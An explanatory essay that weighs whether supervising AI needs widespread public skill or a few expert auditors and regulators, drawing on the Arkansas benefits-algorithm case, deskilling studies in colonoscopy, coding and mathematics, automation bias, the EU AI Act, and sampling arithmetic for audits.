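# Whether supervising AI requires widespread public skill or a small number of expert overseers

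## What it means for a society to supervise AI

Supervising artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what AI systems and their makers do, judging whether it is acceptable, and getting it changed when it is not. Some supervisors work much more closely with the system than others. A radiologist reads an AI-written scan report before signing it, a hospital tracks the same tool's error rate over a year, and a regulator questions the company that built it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty by requiring human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

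The work of supervising AI is growing because governments and companies are using it in more decisions about people's lives. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) reports that Florida's lawmakers included an AI system for checking food-aid eligibility in the state's 2027 budget, and that New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini model to streamline unemployment claims. Such systems make mistakes that somebody has to catch, and who should do so is an open question. A society could try to maintain the skill of checking AI in most of its population, leave the job to a small number of auditors, inspectors and regulators, or mix the two. The answer depends largely on which part of supervision one means, and writers on the subject use its terms loosely.

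### Oversight, control, verification, audit, inspection

Oversight means observing and evaluating what an AI system or its maker does, with the power to have it corrected. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person who can only watch a system cannot reduce its risks, and neither can a person with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button. They say an effective overseer needs causal power (the means to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see a risk and know what would avert it), self-control, and intentions that fit the job. Someone who lacks self-control may let their mind wander during a dull shift watching a fleet of driverless cars, even if they have the knowledge and a working stop button.

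*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "supervision" to mean control and oversight together. Control consists of limits and interventions, applied before or while a system runs, that keep it from doing harm. Oversight takes place either at the level of governance or after the fact. For example, a cap on the dose that a hospital infusion pump can deliver is control, while reviewing the pump's records every month, and lowering the cap if they show near misses, is oversight. Oversight that aims to prevent a failure has to work through some form of control.

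The boundary between oversight and control is not sharp. One can describe a human checker at the end of an automated production line as overseeing the line or as one of its controls, and Manheim and Homewood treat the choice as a management decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on the spot as an overseer, whereas Manheim and Homewood would class much of the same work as control. The label matters little here because somebody has to see the error either way, and Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight.

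Verification is the narrower task of checking whether a particular output or claim is correct. For example, a caseworker might look up an applicant's income to see whether an AI-drafted refusal states it correctly, or an outside expert might confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model.

An audit is a structured examination of a system or company against stated claims or standards, by someone independent of it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the terms used in testing and certification, adds that the requirements must exist before the audit starts, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. The standard uses "audit" more broadly and allows a company to audit itself. It calls such work "first-party", even when an outside consultant does it under the company's control, and reserves "third-party" for work by a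 body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. A statement that a company "has had an audit" could refer to either kind, so readers may want to ask which.

Inspection, in the same standard, is an examination of something against detailed requirements, or against general ones where the inspector uses professional judgement. Governments use the word in a stronger sense, to mean an examination of a business by an official with legal powers of access. This sense is more useful for AI because access is hard to get. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that when AI developers let outsiders see non-public information, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. An official with legal powers does not need such a contract. However, there are few officials, and the OECD's *12 point checklist*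 for regulators acknowledges that inspections "cannot take place everywhere and address everything".

### Capacity, demand and the gap between them

The amount of oversight a society has can differ from the amount it could have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides useful terms for describing this. The paper is about AI companies that use AI to do their own research, but the terms also apply to a hospital or a welfare office. Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs. Oversight capacity is the expertise, time, tools and access available to achieve it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved.

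That subtraction does not include capacity. An organisation can have the people and tools and not use them, because oversight costs money or because managers are negligent.

Suppose a benefits agency needs careful review of 1,000 AI-drafted refusals a week. Its trained staff have the time and the files to review 800, but they properly review only 300 because their managers reward speed. Of the 700 that remain, training or hiring more reviewers can deal with the 200 that exceed the staff's capacity. Extra skill does nothing about the other 500, which the staff could review properly if their incentives were different. Proposals to teach the public to check AI and proposals to train more auditors both mainly aim to raise capacity, so both are open to the objection that the capacity may go unused.

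AI affects both the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it. Chan and colleagues expect automated researchers to raise demand by producing more code and more decisions for people to review, while AI monitoring tools could raise capacity and more reliable systems could lower demand. Automation might also give human researchers more time for oversight, although Chan and colleagues note that the researchers could just as well use that time to make AI more capable.

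Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation to get a rough measure of the oversight actually achieved when no better measure exists. If an agency reviews half its cases, spots 60% of the errors in them and corrects 90% of those it spots, it corrects 27% of all errors (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9), assuming errors are just as common in the cases it skips. Because the figures are multiplied, an agency that seldom corrects errors will score low however good its detection is.

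### What there is to supervise

The smallest thing people can supervise is a single AI output, such as a refusal letter, a scan report, or a block of code. Gaube and colleagues call supervising outputs as they appear "real-time" oversight, and the person who does it is usually close to the case.

Some faults of an AI system in use can't be seen in any single output. Each of a thousand refusals may look reasonable even though together they fall unfairly on one group. To correct such faults, somebody has to collect the results over days or weeks and then change the system or the way people work with it. Gaube and colleagues call this "systemic" oversight. Problems can also come from the setting in which a system is used. The provider (the company that makes the system) may have built a sound model that the deployer (the organisation that uses it) applies to a task it does not suit.

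Supervising AI also means supervising the company that develops it. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing models one by one misses part of the risk, because harm can arise from a model that the company uses only internally, from weak security against theft, or from the way managers decide that a product is safe enough. An outsider needs internal records and interviews with staff to judge these risks.

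Overseers also need supervision. An auditor who depends on a company for fees may grow lenient, and a regulator may come to serve the industry it regulates, which is known as capture. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

### Four abilities, and who had them in Arkansas

Supervising anything takes four abilities: noticing that something seems wrong, checking whether it is, finding the cause, and forcing a correction. A case of wrongly refused benefits shows that people in very different positions can hold these abilities.

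Until 2016 a nurse visited each applicant to one Arkansas disability programme and decided how many hours of home care the state would pay for. That year the state began calculating the hours with an algorithm that worked from a questionnaire and was much simpler than today's AI models. The recipients noticed a problem, and they needed no technical knowledge to see that their caregiver was coming for fewer hours. Seven of them sued in January 2017. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, a summary of a ruling in the case, the plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43%.

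But a cut in hours is not necessarily an error. Checking whether a particular person needed more hours took someone who could judge care needs, as the nurses had done. An appeals process should provide that check, but it may not. In Idaho, where the state used a similar tool, an official hearing an appeal would say that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise", according to a lawyer there interviewed for The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020).

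Finding the cause was harder. Kevin De Liban, the legal-aid lawyer who led the Arkansas case, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked, and that he eventually worked it out himself. The Markup reported that during the litigation, advocates discovered the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. De Liban was not a software engineer, and relied on persistence and the lawsuit.

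A judge forced the correction, on grounds unrelated to cerebral palsy. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court ruled in May 2018 that the state had not given the public proper notice of the change, and barred it from using the method for anyone until it did. An earlier order, from February 2017, had protected only the seven plaintiffs. The court could therefore compel a correction without understanding the algorithm, but more than two years passed between the tool's introduction and the order that covered everyone. The state introduced a new system in 2019, and De Liban said that its assessment cut off about 30% of people who had previously qualified.

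Automated benefits systems have also failed outside Arkansas. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 court dockets on disability, unemployment and food benefits and traced wrong decisions to flawed data, poor design choices and the limits of the systems, problems that were legal and organisational as well as technical. Court dockets include only cases in which someone noticed a problem and managed to sue, so they don't show how often people noticed one but got no further. A man in Texas almost got no further in 2022. He and his daughter were living in his car and qualified for aid, but the state refused them, and according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, he rang repeatedly without reaching anyone who could explain why. Legal-aid lawyers later traced the refusals to the state's automated system.

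Sterz and colleagues require the same person to have both knowledge and power. In a society, different people can have them, as long as a complaint from someone who notices a fault reaches someone who can check it, and the finding reaches someone who can act on it.

### Few or many?

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue for spreading the skill widely because nobody can directly supervise every algorithmic decision. They say oversight has to become a "distributed social capacity" that schools, professional training and lifelong learning build up. People would need enough shared discernment to recognise when a result needs scrutiny, but not identical expertise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds urgency by arguing that continued use of AI agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them.

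Some people favor relying on a few experts because outsiders cannot see for themselves how safe AI systems are. Brundage and colleagues point out that many facts about the safety of the leading systems are confidential and take expertise to interpret, so they want independent auditors to examine them and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on. In its strongest form, this view holds that the public needs trustworthy guarantees but no skills of its own, just as passengers board an aircraft without being able to inspect it.

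The two camps are partly talking about supervising different things. Imagine a country where one company's AI model drafts 10 million decisions a day across 1,000 uses, such as benefit claims, loan applications, scan reports and school places. A different organisation deploys the model in each use, at an average of 10,000 drafts a day. A draft takes effect when that organisation adopts it, whether or not anyone has read it first. A handful of auditors and officials examine the company. The country therefore has 10 million outputs a day to supervise, as well as 1,000 systems in use, one company and a handful of overseers.

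Members of the public are well placed to notice an error in a single output, since the person who receives a refusal often knows the facts of the case better than anyone. Checking the output requires people who know the rules of that particular use, perhaps a few dozen in each organisation and tens of thousands in the country. If the fault lies inside the model, only the provider and a few outsiders have the access needed to find it. Compelling a correction requires legal authority, which is deliberately given to few people, though seven recipients in Arkansas were able to start that process.

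When a company is being supervised, even noticing problems depends more on a few experts, because the public sees almost nothing of the company's internal decisions. When the overseers themselves are being supervised, it is unclear whether this depends more on the public or on experts. Few people can judge the technical quality of an auditor's work, but if only other experts may judge it, it is equally unclear who should judge those experts.

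The objects also differ in how many drafts a mistake can affect. A deployer's error in setting up one use can affect 10,000 drafts a day, and a flaw in the model can affect all 10 million. A claimant who has only one refusal letter cannot tell whether the deployer or the provider was at fault.

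## The argument that people must keep the skills AI takes over

The case for distributed skill, meaning an ability to check AI that a large share of the population holds, draws on an old worry about machines. People who stop doing a job forget how to do it, and then they cannot tell when the machine gets it wrong. Applied to the supervision of AI, the worry becomes an argument with four premises:

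1. Checking a piece of work takes the skill to do it.
2. People lose the skills they hand to AI, or never gain them.
3. Enough individual losses add up to a loss for society.
4. No institution can make up for that loss.

If all four premises hold, a society that wants to supervise AI must keep most of its people practised in the work it hands over to AI. Writers who make the argument rarely put it this bluntly, and they disagree about who needs the skill and how much.

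### Who makes the argument

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, makes this argument most directly. It argues that overseers stay competent through practice, and that oversight weakens as AI improves because AI now does the work that gave them that practice. For instance, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may no longer notice when somebody has strategically left out a clause. The article recommends that employers have such people work without AI at regular intervals, as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Its demanding test is whether the overseer could still do the whole job unaided.

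Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a lower requirement in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*. They define a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" as the minimum understanding of a task that a person in a given role must retain for their oversight to be meaningful. Its three parts are verification, reconstruction and boundary awareness. Verification is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in a fluent answer. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning without the AI's summary, and boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high to go on. Being good at one does not make up for being bad at another.

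Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse abruptly once people's understanding falls below a threshold, because AI makes up for the missing understanding on ordinary days and the weakness shows only when something unusual happens. On this account, more reliable AI can make the problem worse, since people have fewer failures to learn from. The mechanism is plausible, but Lin and colleagues do not measure where the threshold lies in any job or show that the decline is sudden rather than gradual. They suggest that employers could look for the threshold by planting errors in patient charts or code and seeing what staff find without AI help.

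Xie and Cullen go furthest, wanting oversight skills spread through the whole of society. They point out that laws and guidelines are usually written for cases where a clinician or financial analyst approves an output, while most people meet AI in social media feeds and recommendations, where nobody has that job. They also argue most explicitly that institutions cannot fill the gap. In their view, rules and technical audits are expensive because they need constant revision as the technology changes, whereas human judgement stays useful from one generation of technology to the next. Their paper is theoretical, with no data on what the teaching would cost or whether it would work. The skills they want to teach, which include weighing sources, reflecting on one's own thinking and knowing when to pause, are also rather different from those AI takes over. A person could have all of them and still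 be unable to read a scan.

Only Xie and Cullen make an argument about the general public. The World Economic Forum article and Lin and colleagues mainly discuss workplace overseers, the doctors, lawyers and caseworkers who check AI output as part of their ordinary work. Evidence that these people are losing their skills would be a reason to protect those skills at work, but extending that conclusion to the general public would require a further argument.

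### How much of the skill checking takes

Checking work does not always require the skill to do it. A diner who cannot cook can tell that a soup is too salty, and some work, such as a sudoku, is far easier to check than to do. Lin and colleagues agree. They say that a software developer who oversees AI-written code need not remember the syntax, but does need to know what the code assumes and how it can fail.

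In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) divide programming into writing code, reading it, debugging it and understanding the concepts behind it. They expect the details of writing code to matter less as AI tools spread, and they think people need the other three abilities to supervise what AI writes.

How much skill a check takes also depends on what the AI produces. When a system marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can look at the spot. When it proposes a diagnosis in confident prose, checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, hypothesizes that this is one reason AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended cases. If so, the claim that people must keep the skills AI takes over, taken literally, is close to true for the kind of work that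 language models have made easy to hand over.

### Losing a skill one already has

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. Each doctor had already performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?* The tool was available only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after it arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

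That is a large drop in a short time, and it has several possible explanations. As Sánchez points out, the study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients or in the season could account for some of the drop. The doctors may also have become less attentive on days without AI rather than less able. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, quotes Budzyń and colleagues as suggesting "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". Whether the doctors lost attention or skill makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma goes unseen, but it affects the remedy, because attention can come back much faster than skill.

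*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rougher measure than adenoma detection because it does not require laboratory confirmation. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The rate for the six experienced doctors changed little, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

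The two studies, which share a co-author, Yuichi Mori, can both be right. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. Budzyń and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.69 for finding an adenoma, where 1 would mean no change. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the estimate for polyps was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting fall as big as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one would fit the data. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

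Other colonoscopy studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years of AI use, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal", although doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but they compared only six doctors.

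The full loss of skill may take longer than three months, or even three years, to appear. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, looked at accountants who had relied on an automated (non-AI) system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Never gaining the skill

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers have randomised who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin, working through a research programme at the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the group that had access to AI during the tasks and 67% for the group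 that did not. The group with AI was not significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

The gap was widest on debugging, the skill one would most want in someone who supervises AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI got more practice at it. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical AI user ran into one. If they are right, people may not have to keep doing a task in order to check it, but they do have to do some of it themselves to learn how.

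Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had the AI write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or verify their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. The study lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that do the whole job, as in much of today's AI coding, but they did not test that.

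Larger trials in other subjects point the same way. Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students a chatbot that would supply answers. According to Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, those students' practice scores rose by 48%, but they then did 17% worse in an exam than students who had never had AI. A version that guided students through the problem raised practice scores by 127% and did not harm their exam results. The effect on learning was less clear in adults. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had 573 consultants attempt data science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT did better work, but there was no evidence that they could answer technical questions any better afterwards without it.

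Even a few minutes of AI help can make people perform worse once it is removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let adults solve fraction problems with AI, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, former AI users solved 71% of the remaining problems and the control group solved 77%. (An earlier version showed 57% against 74%, but the way it excluded weak participants may have inflated the gap.) People who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Again, participants chose how to use the AI. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, so part of the effect may be that people made less effort once the AI was gone.

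Some results are more favorable to AI. Tsipursky mentions a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with its help. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help had no reliable advantage once they played without it, but those who had most often reasoned aloud did better than people who had never had AI help. The AI users also rated their own unassisted success more highly than the others did, and people who overestimate what they have learned are unlikely to seek practice.

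Very little of this research is about the skill of checking. One exception is *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which summarises a study of people who used AI for verification over several weeks. AI helped while they were using it, but their accuracy before getting help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined over the weeks.

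The evidence for lost or missing skills is therefore good for learners who let AI supply the answers, but weak for professionals who have already mastered a task. It also reflects how people use AI more than AI itself. If students can use an AI tutor that withholds the answer, a society that wants to preserve a skill has options besides avoiding AI.

### Skilled people also miss errors

People who keep their skills may still fail to use them, because even trained professionals are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

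Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's suggestions on three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it does show that 20 hours of training did not stop bad advice from making physicians' reasoning worse.

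Skill offers some protection against AI errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%, so even they misjudged most of the cases with wrong suggestions. The experiment exaggerates the danger, because its suggestions were wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use, and no patient's health was at stake.

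An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a small British study, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Skilled people can still do better overall with AI. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and the reading workload fell by 44%. An overseer who is biased towards the machine can still be part of a better system if the machine is good and somebody has measured how well the two perform together.

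Skilled people can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh and colleagues gave complex written cases to 50 physicians, some of whom could use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, though the trial did not test this. The result is a problem for anyone who relies on retained skill as the main safeguard, because models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, while physicians' skills presumably have not.

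Some faults are invisible to any individual, however skilled. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. As Sánchez notes, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge a model's error rate from what they see. Better clinical skills on the ward would not have solved this problem, because someone had to collect the results from many patients.

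### What EU law asks of workplace overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on workplace overseers for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and public benefits. It splits the responsibility between two articles.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

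Article 26 binds the deployer, which must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It also has to monitor how the system performs and tell the provider about risks it discovers. (A separate duty in Article 4 concerns AI literacy among staff in general.)

Both sets of duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses. EU negotiators have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. For now, a caseworker or radiologist who checks AI output does so under whatever rules their employer, their profession and other laws impose. Those laws include the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators already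 refuse to accept a token human review under that regulation, and expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

Even once the new duties apply, neither article will specify what share of errors an overseer should catch or require a deployer to test its overseers without the AI. A hospital could appoint well-qualified radiologists, train them, give them every power the Act lists, and still not know whether they would notice a wrong suggestion. The results from the 44 physicians suggest that awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard.

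### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require, and that by relying on it, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the frontline worker who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that worker can take the blame instead of the officials who chose the software.

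Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then get a say.

One reply is that where oversight is poor, it should be improved. Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that in some settings no human may be able to oversee the system. They recommend choosing overseers deliberately, training them, giving them time and tools, backing them with people who monitor the system's results over weeks or months, and judging the whole arrangement by whether it reduces harm. Lin and colleagues consider who should be blamed when oversight fails. They say that where an overseer cannot realistically understand the system, the organisation should redesign the work, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility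 to a team that can handle it, and that accountability should shift accordingly.

These replies concede quite a lot to Green, since neither defends treating a process as safe just because a person is at the end of it. The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Green would keep an algorithm out of use until the agency has shown that its overseers catch errors, whereas the AI Act requires a deployer to assign suitable people but not to prove that they succeed. The sepsis model supports Green on this point, because qualified professionals were there to receive its alerts and their presence did not reveal how poorly it performed.

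A defender of oversight rules could still argue that agencies will adopt imperfect systems anyway, and that a reviewer who catches a third of the errors is better than no reviewer. The second point is true as long as having a reviewer doesn't lead the agency to accept a worse system than it would without one.

### From individual losses to a loss for society

How much society loses when people lose a skill depends on whether they were the ones using it to check AI's work, so individual losses don't simply add up to a loss for society. If 19 out of 20 people forget how to do something and the twentieth does all the checking, society may have lost very little.

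A group can also perform worse even when each member improves. Suppose two doctors read the same scans independently and each misses 20% of tumours. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same tumour only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Suppose both then come to rely completely on the same AI, which misses 10%. Testing each doctor separately would show an improvement, because each now misses only 10%. But both now miss the same tumours, so the share missed by the pair rises from 4% to 10%.

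Perhaps the best argument for keeping skill widespread is that people who judge in different ways can catch each other's mistakes, and they lose that advantage when they all rely on one model. But not everyone needs to be skilled, because a few readers who work without the AI, or with a different one, would restore much of the protection.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to tell whether such losses are already accumulating. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. Usage records have that scale, but they show what users get done with AI and reveal little about what they could do without it. The paper therefore does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. The fear of a society-wide loss is reasonable, but no measurement yet supports it.

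### Medicines and bridges

The history of medicines suggests that a society can lose a common skill and still keep oversight. Many households once made their own remedies from plants they could recognise. Today hardly anyone can tell what is in a tablet by examining it, and most doctors can't either. If mass skill were essential, the oversight of medicines should have collapsed, but it has not.

Oversight of medicines improved, but only after disasters. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that its maker had not tested for toxicity. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Specialists now examine drug trials on everyone's behalf, and trials can reveal harms that patients and their doctors would miss. The painkiller Vioxx, for example, raised the risk of heart attacks, but these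 are so common that doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient had one. Clinical trials exposed the problem, and the manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

The public also depends on engineers for safe bridges, and engineers can fail. In 2007 a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed and killed 13 people, although state inspectors had been examining it every year. Federal investigators traced the collapse to steel connecting plates that the designers had made too thin in the 1960s. It is hard to see how a more skilled public would have helped, because finding the error required another engineer to redo the original calculations.

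So an institution can sometimes make up for the loss of a widespread skill. However, the public still plays a part in overseeing medicines. Patients notice side effects, and since 2005 people across Britain have been able to report them directly to the medicines regulator. Oversight has survived even though the public can no longer verify a drug, but it would be much harder to maintain if people could not notice that something is wrong and complain.

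AI differs from tablets and bridges in two ways that partly restore the original argument. Bridge inspectors belong to a profession that still designs bridges, so they kept their skill even though the public had none. AI may take over the specialists' work too, including the junior jobs in which they learn it. Tablets of the same drug are meant to be identical, so one set of trials covers them all, but each AI-drafted benefit refusal depends on one person's circumstances. Testing the model can show how often it makes mistakes, but not which refusals are wrong.

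A regulator can hire people faster than schools can educate the public, since a curriculum change made this year would take decades to reach most adults. Xie and Cullen are right that rules for AI need frequent revision, and new models do arrive every few months, but this is a weaker objection to relying on regulators than it looks.

Their point about everyday use is harder to answer. When somebody asks a chatbot at home about a rash or a rental contract, no inspector or workplace overseer reads the reply, so only the person who asked can question it. Even then, that person may need fewer skills than the ones AI takes over. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, says society should treat a short list of skills as "non-negotiable". His examples include verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information,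 but not reading a scan.

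## How much checking has to be done

How many skilled people a society needs depends on how much checking there is to do. In the imagined country described earlier, one company's model drafts 10 million decisions a day across 1,000 uses. Suppose a trained person takes ten minutes to check a draft against the file. Checking every draft would take about 1.67 million hours a day, which would require about 208,000 reviewers working eight hours each. Allowing for leave and breaks would raise that number.

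This works out at 208 reviewers for each use. An organisation with 40 people who know the rules could check about a fifth of its 10,000 daily drafts, if those people did nothing else.

Checking a case often takes less time than deciding it, so the total is less hopeless than it looks. If officials used to spend 40 minutes on a case, the same 10 million decisions would have taken about 833,000 people, and a country that checked every draft would still save three-quarters of the work. Xie and Cullen's premise that nobody can directly supervise every algorithmic decision is therefore too strong for benefit claims and loan applications, though it holds for social media feeds, which people never put together by hand. In offices the obstacle is mostly money, since an employer who bought an AI system to cut staff may not want to keep a quarter of them as reviewers.

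### What a sample can show

Someone who wants to know whether a system works, rather than to correct each mistake, can read a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of drafts are faulty. The chance that one randomly chosen draft is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one faulty draft, the overseer needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives

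n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p this is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The table below assumes ten minutes a case and a working year of 1,650 hours.

| Share of drafts that are faulty | Faulty drafts a day, whole country | Cases in one sample | Work for one sample | Work for a sample in each of 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 299 | 50 hours | 30 person-years |
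| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours | 300 person-years |
| 1 in a million | 10 | about 3 million | 300 person-years | 300,000 person-years |

The formula does not include the total number of decisions. If the country went from producing 10 million drafts a day to 100 million, an overseer looking for a fault that occurs in 1% of drafts would still need to check 299.

The best arithmetical argument for leaving supervision to a small body is that organisations using the same model share its faults. A flaw that spoils 1% of drafts everywhere will probably show up in about 50 hours of reading. The readers would have to know the rules for benefits, loans, scans and school places, so a small team of specialists would have to split the 50 hours.

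If all 299 drafts are sound, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts are faulty. Measuring a fault rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 cases. Checking a sample also corrects almost none of the faults by itself. At a 1% fault rate, the model produces 100,000 faulty drafts a day, and the team will find about three of them in 299 cases. The other claimants with faulty drafts get a correct decision only if they complain, or if somebody traces the cause and reopens old cases.

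### Where sampling runs out

Many faults belong to one use of a model rather than to the model itself, as when a hospital and a welfare office each set up the same model badly in different ways. Finding these faults requires a sample from every use. Being 95% sure of catching a fault that appears in 1% of drafts takes 299 cases per use. For 1,000 uses, that is 299,000 cases, or about 30 person-years of work, which a national body could still staff. If 100 of those uses had a fault in exactly 1% of their drafts, the checks would miss about five of them. Being 99% sure would take 459 cases per use.

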